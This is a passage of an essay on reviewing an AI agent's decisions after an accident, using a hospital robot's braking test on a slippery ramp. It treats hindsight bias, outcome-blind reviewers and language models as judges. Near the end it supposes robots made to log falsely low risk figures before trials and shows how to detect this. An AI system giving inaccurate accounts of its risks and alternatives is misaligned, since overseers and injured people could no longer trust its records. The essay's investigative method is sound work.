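An inquiry can go wrong by building a tidy story from scattered evidence. In 1995 an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, and the official investigators attributed the crew's mistakes partly to haste. They cited the captain's request to keep the speed up and, ten minutes later, a four-second exchange in which the pilots accepted a different runway. Dekker objects that they picked such fragments from more than half an hour of flying, and that each had its own context. An inquiry into the robot could make the same mistake by pulling "delivery late", "floor scan skipped" and "speed increased" out of a four-hour log and concluding that its software prioritised speed over safety, when the robot may have skipped the scan only because a trolley was blocking its camera.

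Another error is to offer what people could have done as an explanation of what they did. Dekker accepts that such counterfactuals can help prevent the next accident. But they make a messy stream of activity look like a series of simple choices that the crew got wrong. Johan Bergström, who runs a master's programme in human factors at Lund University, calls this kind of reasoning a trap in a talk transcribed by Adaptive Capacity Labs. One of his examples is the NTSB's report on a 2013 crash in San Francisco, which notes that the pilots did not abandon their landing until it was too late. He would rather know why continuing the landing made sense to them.

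Investigators judging whether the exploration was necessary can't follow this advice completely, because a claim like "a simulation would have prevented the accident" is a counterfactual. But they can establish what happened before considering alternatives, and then estimate how likely each one was to work instead of assuming it would have.

Dekker also warns against judging people by data that investigators gathered afterwards. Boeing listed the instruments that would have shown the Cali crew that their aircraft was turning left. Dekker replies that data can be physically available without being *observable* to someone busy with other tasks. The same distinction applies to a machine. Anyone who opens the robot's camera image at full size may see a sheen on the ramp, but if the software shrinks each image before analysing it, the sheen may never have reached the part of the program that chose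 to brake.

### Recovering the view from inside

Dekker's method starts with a list of events in order, written in the ordinary language of the work. "10:41:50, robot reaches the top of ramp C, no stopping distance on file" is better than "robot fails to assess risk", which already contains a diagnosis. The investigator divides a long sequence into episodes and works out what was happening and what data was available in each one. The investigator then identifies what the people were trying to do, what they knew and what they were paying attention to. General descriptions, such as "the robot treated an unfamiliar floor as a familiar one", come only after these steps, and the investigator links each one to specific evidence so that others can check it.

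Much of this is easier with an AI agent than with a pilot. The agent's logs may preserve exactly what its sensors recorded, and investigators can restore the same software and run it again. In *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023), researchers translated a simulated car's program into logic so that investigators could ask what it would have done in other situations. The car had detected another car signalling a right turn, then entered the intersection without the right of way and crashed.

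Judson and colleagues use two questions to distinguish whether the car was driving reasonably, driving impatiently, or looking for chances to cause a crash.

| Explanation | Could a different turn signal have made it stay put? | If it had arrived first and the other car was not signalling, would it have waited? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Yes | No |
| Impatient | No | No |
| Looking for a crash | No | Yes |

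The reasonable car and the crash-seeking car could both explain that going straight probably wouldn't cause a crash and would bring the car closer to its goal. An agent's stated reasons are therefore weak evidence of why it acted. If the robot logged that it braked "to measure stopping distance safely", investigators should rerun the decision with a person standing at the bottom of the ramp and see whether its choice changes.

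This logical method can cover every situation within a chosen range, but it needs more computing than ordinary testing, which can limit it to smaller programs. The company that controls the software must also provide access. For a large neural network, investigators will usually have to repeat the run many times instead. Because results can vary between runs, investigators should report how often the robot chose the braking test and include unchanged control runs, as in ReplayRCA.

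Dekker's *local rationality principle* holds that what people do makes sense to them, given their knowledge, goals and limited time. This assumption doesn't carry over to software, because a bug can make a program do something that serves none of its goals. Investigators therefore have to check whether the braking test made sense given the robot's instructions and data.

### Seven steps, applied to the ramp

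Dekker's method explains a decision but doesn't produce a verdict on whether it was necessary. The following procedure combines his method with the necessity test:

1. Fix decision time.
2. Restore the simulator, data and contacts as they were then.
3. Have people who don't know the outcome design the tests, searches and questions.
4. Mix the case with similar trials that ended well.
5. Estimate p, r and c as ranges.
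6. Admit the outcome as evidence.
7. Report whether the verdict holds across the ranges.

Reviewers can easily place the decision too late. The robot may have sent its brake command halfway down the ramp, but if the floor was slippery enough, it couldn't have stopped once it started down. In that case, it committed itself at the top, and a wheel slip on the way down came too late to count as a warning. The hospital's decision to reopen the ramp that morning and the developer's decision to release software that allowed braking tests near people need separate reconstructions.

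Restoring the data means checking both when each record was made and when it became accessible. Suppose a robot in another building slipped on a new coating at nine that morning, before the braking test, but the fleet uploads its logs at midnight. A search of the fleet's logs at the time of the test would not have found the slip. The inquiry also needs the simulator version installed that day and the facilities manager's schedule, including any other requests she was handling.

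### Reviewers who don't know the ending

*Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field* (Gordon, 2014) describes an exercise for Israeli intelligence cadets that resembles the third step. The cadets receive intelligence much like what was available before the 1973 Yom Kippur War, altered just enough to disguise its origin, and estimate the chance of an attack. Year after year they fail to predict one, although Israelis commonly regard the war as a gross intelligence failure.

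Gordon heard about the exercise from colleagues who had served in the intelligence corps, so it is an anecdote and not a published experiment. It also leaves open whether action was necessary. A cadet who put the chance of attack at 10 percent would have failed to predict the war, but that chance might still have justified calling up reserves. Reviewers of the ramp should therefore say what they would do as well as what they expect to happen.

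Reviewers who don't know the outcome should also choose the questions. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) tracked a language model's diagnoses in 181 medical cases as it received evidence along two paths. After three requests for evidence, the probability it gave the correct diagnosis had risen by about 30 percentage points on the "Hindsight" path and by 7.5 points on the "Foresight" path. If the Hindsight path benefited from knowledge of the diagnosis, as its name suggests, the difference between them measures how much easier it is to find an answer when someone has already picked the right questions.

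For the ramp, the inquiry could give 20 outside engineers the restored simulator, the robot's data and a realistic budget, and ask them to prepare for a braking test. If six find a danger and cancel the test or clear people from the ramp, that suggests an r of 0.30. With only 20 engineers, though, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.54. This estimate covers only the chance of averting this slide. Other dangers might have been easier or harder to find, so the engineers should also work through earlier tests that hurt people.

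Engineers who receive a single file from an accident inquiry will guess that the trial went wrong, which is the main reason to add trials that ended well. Those trials also show how often a reviewer objects to faultless work. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into successful runs by a simulated support agent and asked a language model to judge the results. The model flagged 84 percent of the runs whose faults had changed the outcome, but it also flagged about 45 percent of the original, faultless versions.

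If the engineers cancel six of 20 ramp tests and, on average, six of 20 comparable tests that ended safely, they saw no special sign of danger in the ramp. Their caution would still have protected the porter, but the loss from needlessly cancelled tests should be counted in c. The comparison also can't show that the developer's usual practice was good enough. If the engineers want to simulate every ramp first, perhaps the developer should always have done so.

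The comparable trials must match what was known at decision time. Choosing only ramps that later proved slippery would bring the outcome back in.

### Estimates as ranges

Suppose the records contain 399 other braking tests that looked like this one when the decision was made, and seven of them hurt someone. That gives a p of about 1.75 percent, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 3.6 percent. The ramp test stays out of the count for now, because the inquiry learned of it only through the accident. The inquiry should base L on the injuries such tests could be expected to cause, not on how badly the porter was hurt.

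The table keeps L at $100,000. For the facilities manager, r comes from the earlier example, in which three of 20 fresh advisers refused the test. For the varied friction, r is the extra chance of averting the harm, and its range is assumed. The low savings figure uses the bottom of both ranges, and the high figure uses the top.

| Alternative source | r | Expected saving (low, best, high) | Cost |
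|---|---|---|---|
| New simulation | 0.12 to 0.54, best 0.30 | $84, $525, $1,944 | $800 to $1,500 |
| Asking the facilities manager | 0.02 to 0.27, best 0.11 | $14, $193, $972 | $30 to $80 |
| Varying the friction in a simulation already set up | 0.10 to 0.50, best 0.34 | $70, $595, $1,800 | $10 to $40 |

If the hospital had already set up a simulation, it should have varied the friction, whatever the values of p and r within their ranges. The other two verdicts don't hold across the full ranges, but p and r are unlikely both to be at the same end, so the extremes make these verdicts look more doubtful than they are. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, there is roughly a one in ten chance that a new $1,000 simulation was worthwhile, and well over a nine in ten chance that a $50 request to the manager was. The inquiry can reasonably say that the robot probably didn't need a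 new simulation but probably should have asked the manager.

The reviewers should record these estimates before anyone tells them about the slide. Afterwards, they may change an estimate only if they name a fact about the situation at the time of the decision that the accident makes more likely, such as visible moisture on the ramp. Kneer and Skoczeń found that people tend to revise such estimates once they know the outcome, so the inquiry should publish both the original and the revised estimates.

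### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Hiding the outcome is the most direct safeguard, because people can't be influenced by something they don't know. Most attempts to reduce the bias in people who already know the outcome have worked less well. Gordon concludes that warnings and instructions to ignore the outcome don't work, and the jury instruction in the drawbridge experiment failed too.

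Asking people to write down reasons why a case might have ended differently has a better record. Hal Arkes and colleagues tested this in 1988. Gordon describes the results of drawing attention to other outcomes as fairly consistent, with the worrying exception that it didn't appear to help professional judges who were evaluating auditors. In that study of the judges, though, the outcome stopped affecting their ratings when they listed everyone who would have been harmed if the auditor had made the opposite assessment and been wrong. In the ramp case, that list would include patients whose medicines arrived late because of a simulation that found nothing.

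A panel may be no less prone to hindsight bias than a single investigator. Gordon cites two studies in which group discussion had no effect on the bias. In two other experiments, practice with feedback didn't reduce it either.

In one experiment that Gordon describes, a longer account of an event produced more hindsight bias than a short one, possibly because it gave people more material to build into a story. This is a problem for Dekker's method, which depends on detailed accounts. An inquiry can reduce the risk by having one team write a timeline that stops at the decision, and a second team, which doesn't know the outcome, estimate p and r from it.

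Courts can split a trial so that jurors decide fault before they hear about the injuries. Peters describes a mock-trial study by Irwin Horowitz and Kenneth Bordens in which defendants won more often when trials were split this way, although the plaintiffs who did win received more money. Even then, jurors know that something bad happened, because there is a trial. If everybody in a hospital has heard about the porter, the inquiry may have to find its reviewers outside the hospital.

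Reviewers can sometimes apply rules written before an accident instead of estimating probabilities. In a study that Gordon describes, US judges decided whether police had good enough grounds for a search. Knowing what the search had found changed the judges' estimates of how likely it had been to succeed, but not their rulings on whether it was legal. Gordon suggests that they relied on rules of thumb, some learned from deciding on warrants before any search took place. A developer's existing rule to simulate every newly coated ramp could help reviewers in a similar way. Such rules work best for situations that recur often, and they can be too lax.

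### Language models as judges

A language model could be a convenient outcome-blind reviewer, since investigators control what information it gets about the case. They should still check that it didn't learn about the accident in training, as it might have with a famous crash such as Tempe. If a model is told the outcome, there is reason to expect hindsight bias.

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases. In the hindsight test, a model read a description of how independent evaluators had assessed a quantity and estimated the figure they had given. It then did this again after being told the true value, which the evaluators hadn't known. On a scale from −1 to 1, where positive scores mean the estimate moved towards the truth, the average was 0.33. All 20 models had positive scores, from 0.12 for the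 smallest Llama model to 0.53 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, while random answers scored 0.01. The smallest Llama's low score may not reflect good judgment, because the model failed to choose an answer in a third of all the tests.

Part of the shift may be reasonable, by Hedden's argument, because competent evaluators tend to be roughly right, so the true value is some evidence of what they estimated. The test also concerned business quantities instead of accidents, and developers have since released much more capable models. But Malberg and colleagues found no clear link between a model's capability and its overall level of bias, so newer models aren't necessarily less biased.

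*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that letting a model reason before answering made it more resistant to six biases, such as preferring longer answers, but hindsight bias was not one of them. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models were more prone than people to see victims as morally better because they had suffered. A model that reads about the porter's injuries might therefore judge the robot's developer more harshly, though the study didn't test that.

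A model that checks the evidence itself may still defer to someone else's opinion. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a model judging whether an agent had moved a database correctly. The model confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but still failed the agent after reading a false note from a supposed expert. It gave the run a score of 0.70, compared with 0.99 without the note. A model may defer in the same way if an inquiry tells it that "investigators believe this test was unnecessary."

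These studies don't establish how much a current model's view of a complete robot log would change if it learned that someone was hurt. An inquiry can measure this for its own case by giving the model the ramp file 50 times with the ending and 50 times without it, and comparing the estimates of p and r. It should do the same with tests that ended well, taken from the same kind of robot, because *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a model judge's error rate can differ between agents. In that paper, estimated success rates ranged from 19 points too low to 10 points too high even after they were corrected for a judge's errors using data from other agents.

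Models may also help check a draft ruling. *BAIT* (2026), a test of whether models can find passages that bias readers, lists signs of hindsight bias such as saying "anyone could have seen this coming" or quoting early warnings without mentioning how uncertain things were at the time. Removing such passages won't correct an inflated r, but finding them can show an investigator which estimates to recheck.

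### Whether reconstruction excuses too much

Critics may object that almost any decision looks reasonable once an investigator has explained it sympathetically. Bergström's version of the method is open to this objection because he argues that the pilots' actions must have made sense to them, or they would not have acted that way. If that is true of every action, investigators can't use it to tell a careful decision from a careless one.

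The procedure avoids this problem because reviewers consider what other competent people would have done with the same information, and whether the precaution's benefits outweighed its downsides. In the ramp case, they would probably fault the robot for not asking the manager.

Reconstruction can also reveal faults that people miss when they blame the nearest decision maker. Dekker gives the example of a 1994 military helicopter crash in Scotland that killed 29 people. An official inquiry found the dead pilots grossly negligent, but according to a newspaper account he cites, nobody looked seriously at reports that the controls of such helicopters had moved without a command. Similarly, if the robot's software shrank the camera image until the sheen disappeared, the robot may have chosen reasonably given the information it received, and the fault may lie in the developer's choice of image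 size.

### Who bears the doubt when records are missing

If the old simulator or the logs no longer exist, the estimates have wider ranges, and sometimes the inquiry can't reach a verdict. But some verdicts hold even when the ranges are very wide. For example, spending $20 to vary the friction would have been worthwhile at any r above about 0.03, even at the lowest estimate of p.

When a verdict does depend on the missing records, someone has to decide which side gets the benefit of the doubt. Several legal scholars have proposed protecting defendants from hindsight bias by requiring "clear and convincing" evidence of negligence, which Gordon says people usually take to mean about 70 percent certainty. Ordinary civil cases require only slightly stronger evidence than the other side's. Gordon also cites a study suggesting that such standards may not affect jurors' decisions at all.

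Peters is wary of reforms that help only defendants. Injured people already face obstacles in bringing claims, and jurors often distrust their motives, so removing one bias that favours injured people could make the whole system less accurate. This concern is especially serious when the developer holds the simulator, the logs and the software. A porter held to a higher standard of proof may need evidence that only the developer can supply.

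Treating doubt according to its source would be fairer. If nobody could have measured the friction of the new coating, the party being judged should get the benefit of the doubt. If the developer could easily have kept the simulator version but didn't, the inquiry should use the plausible value least favourable to the developer. The developer would then have no reason to discard records that might count against it.

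A missing file still wouldn't always prove fault. Suppose only the simulator is missing, so the inquiry sets r at 0.54 and keeps its best estimate of 1.75 percent for p. The expected saving is then $945, less than the $1,000 a simulation would have cost. If the developer also deleted the records of earlier injuries, the inquiry would set p at 3.6 percent, and the expected saving would be $1,944, more than the simulation's cost. But the hospital shouldn't be judged more harshly because of missing records that only the developer could have kept.

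### What to write down before a trial

The developer can prevent much of this doubt by having the robot record its reasons before each trial. In two studies described by Gordon, people who saw the notes they had made while predicting an event showed less hindsight bias when they later recalled their predictions. The notes may simply have reminded them of their answers, so similar notes might not help someone judge another party's decision. The robot's record would at least give an inquiry evidence that the accident could not have influenced.

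For the ramp, a useful record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | How far does the robot travel when braking from 1 metre per second on ramp C? |
| Why it matters | Four medicine deliveries a day use this ramp |
| Alternatives considered | Simulation: $1,000 and half a day. Fleet logs: no hard stops on this coating. Facilities manager: not asked |
| Expected risk | 2 percent chance of injury, based on 399 similar tests |
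| Reasons to call it off | A person within five metres, or an unrecognised surface |
| Versions | Robot software, simulator and map in use |

From this record, investigators would know that the robot had listed the manager as an option but hadn't asked her, so they could go straight to judging whether a $50 request was worthwhile.

A developer might be tempted to make its robots record "risk 0.1 percent, no alternative available" before every trial. Investigators can check such claims against all the trials, including those that ended well. If the robots recorded a 0.1 percent risk of injury before each of 1,000 braking tests, about one test should have hurt someone. If 20 did, the estimates were far too low, and the developer should have noticed long before the robot reached the ramp.
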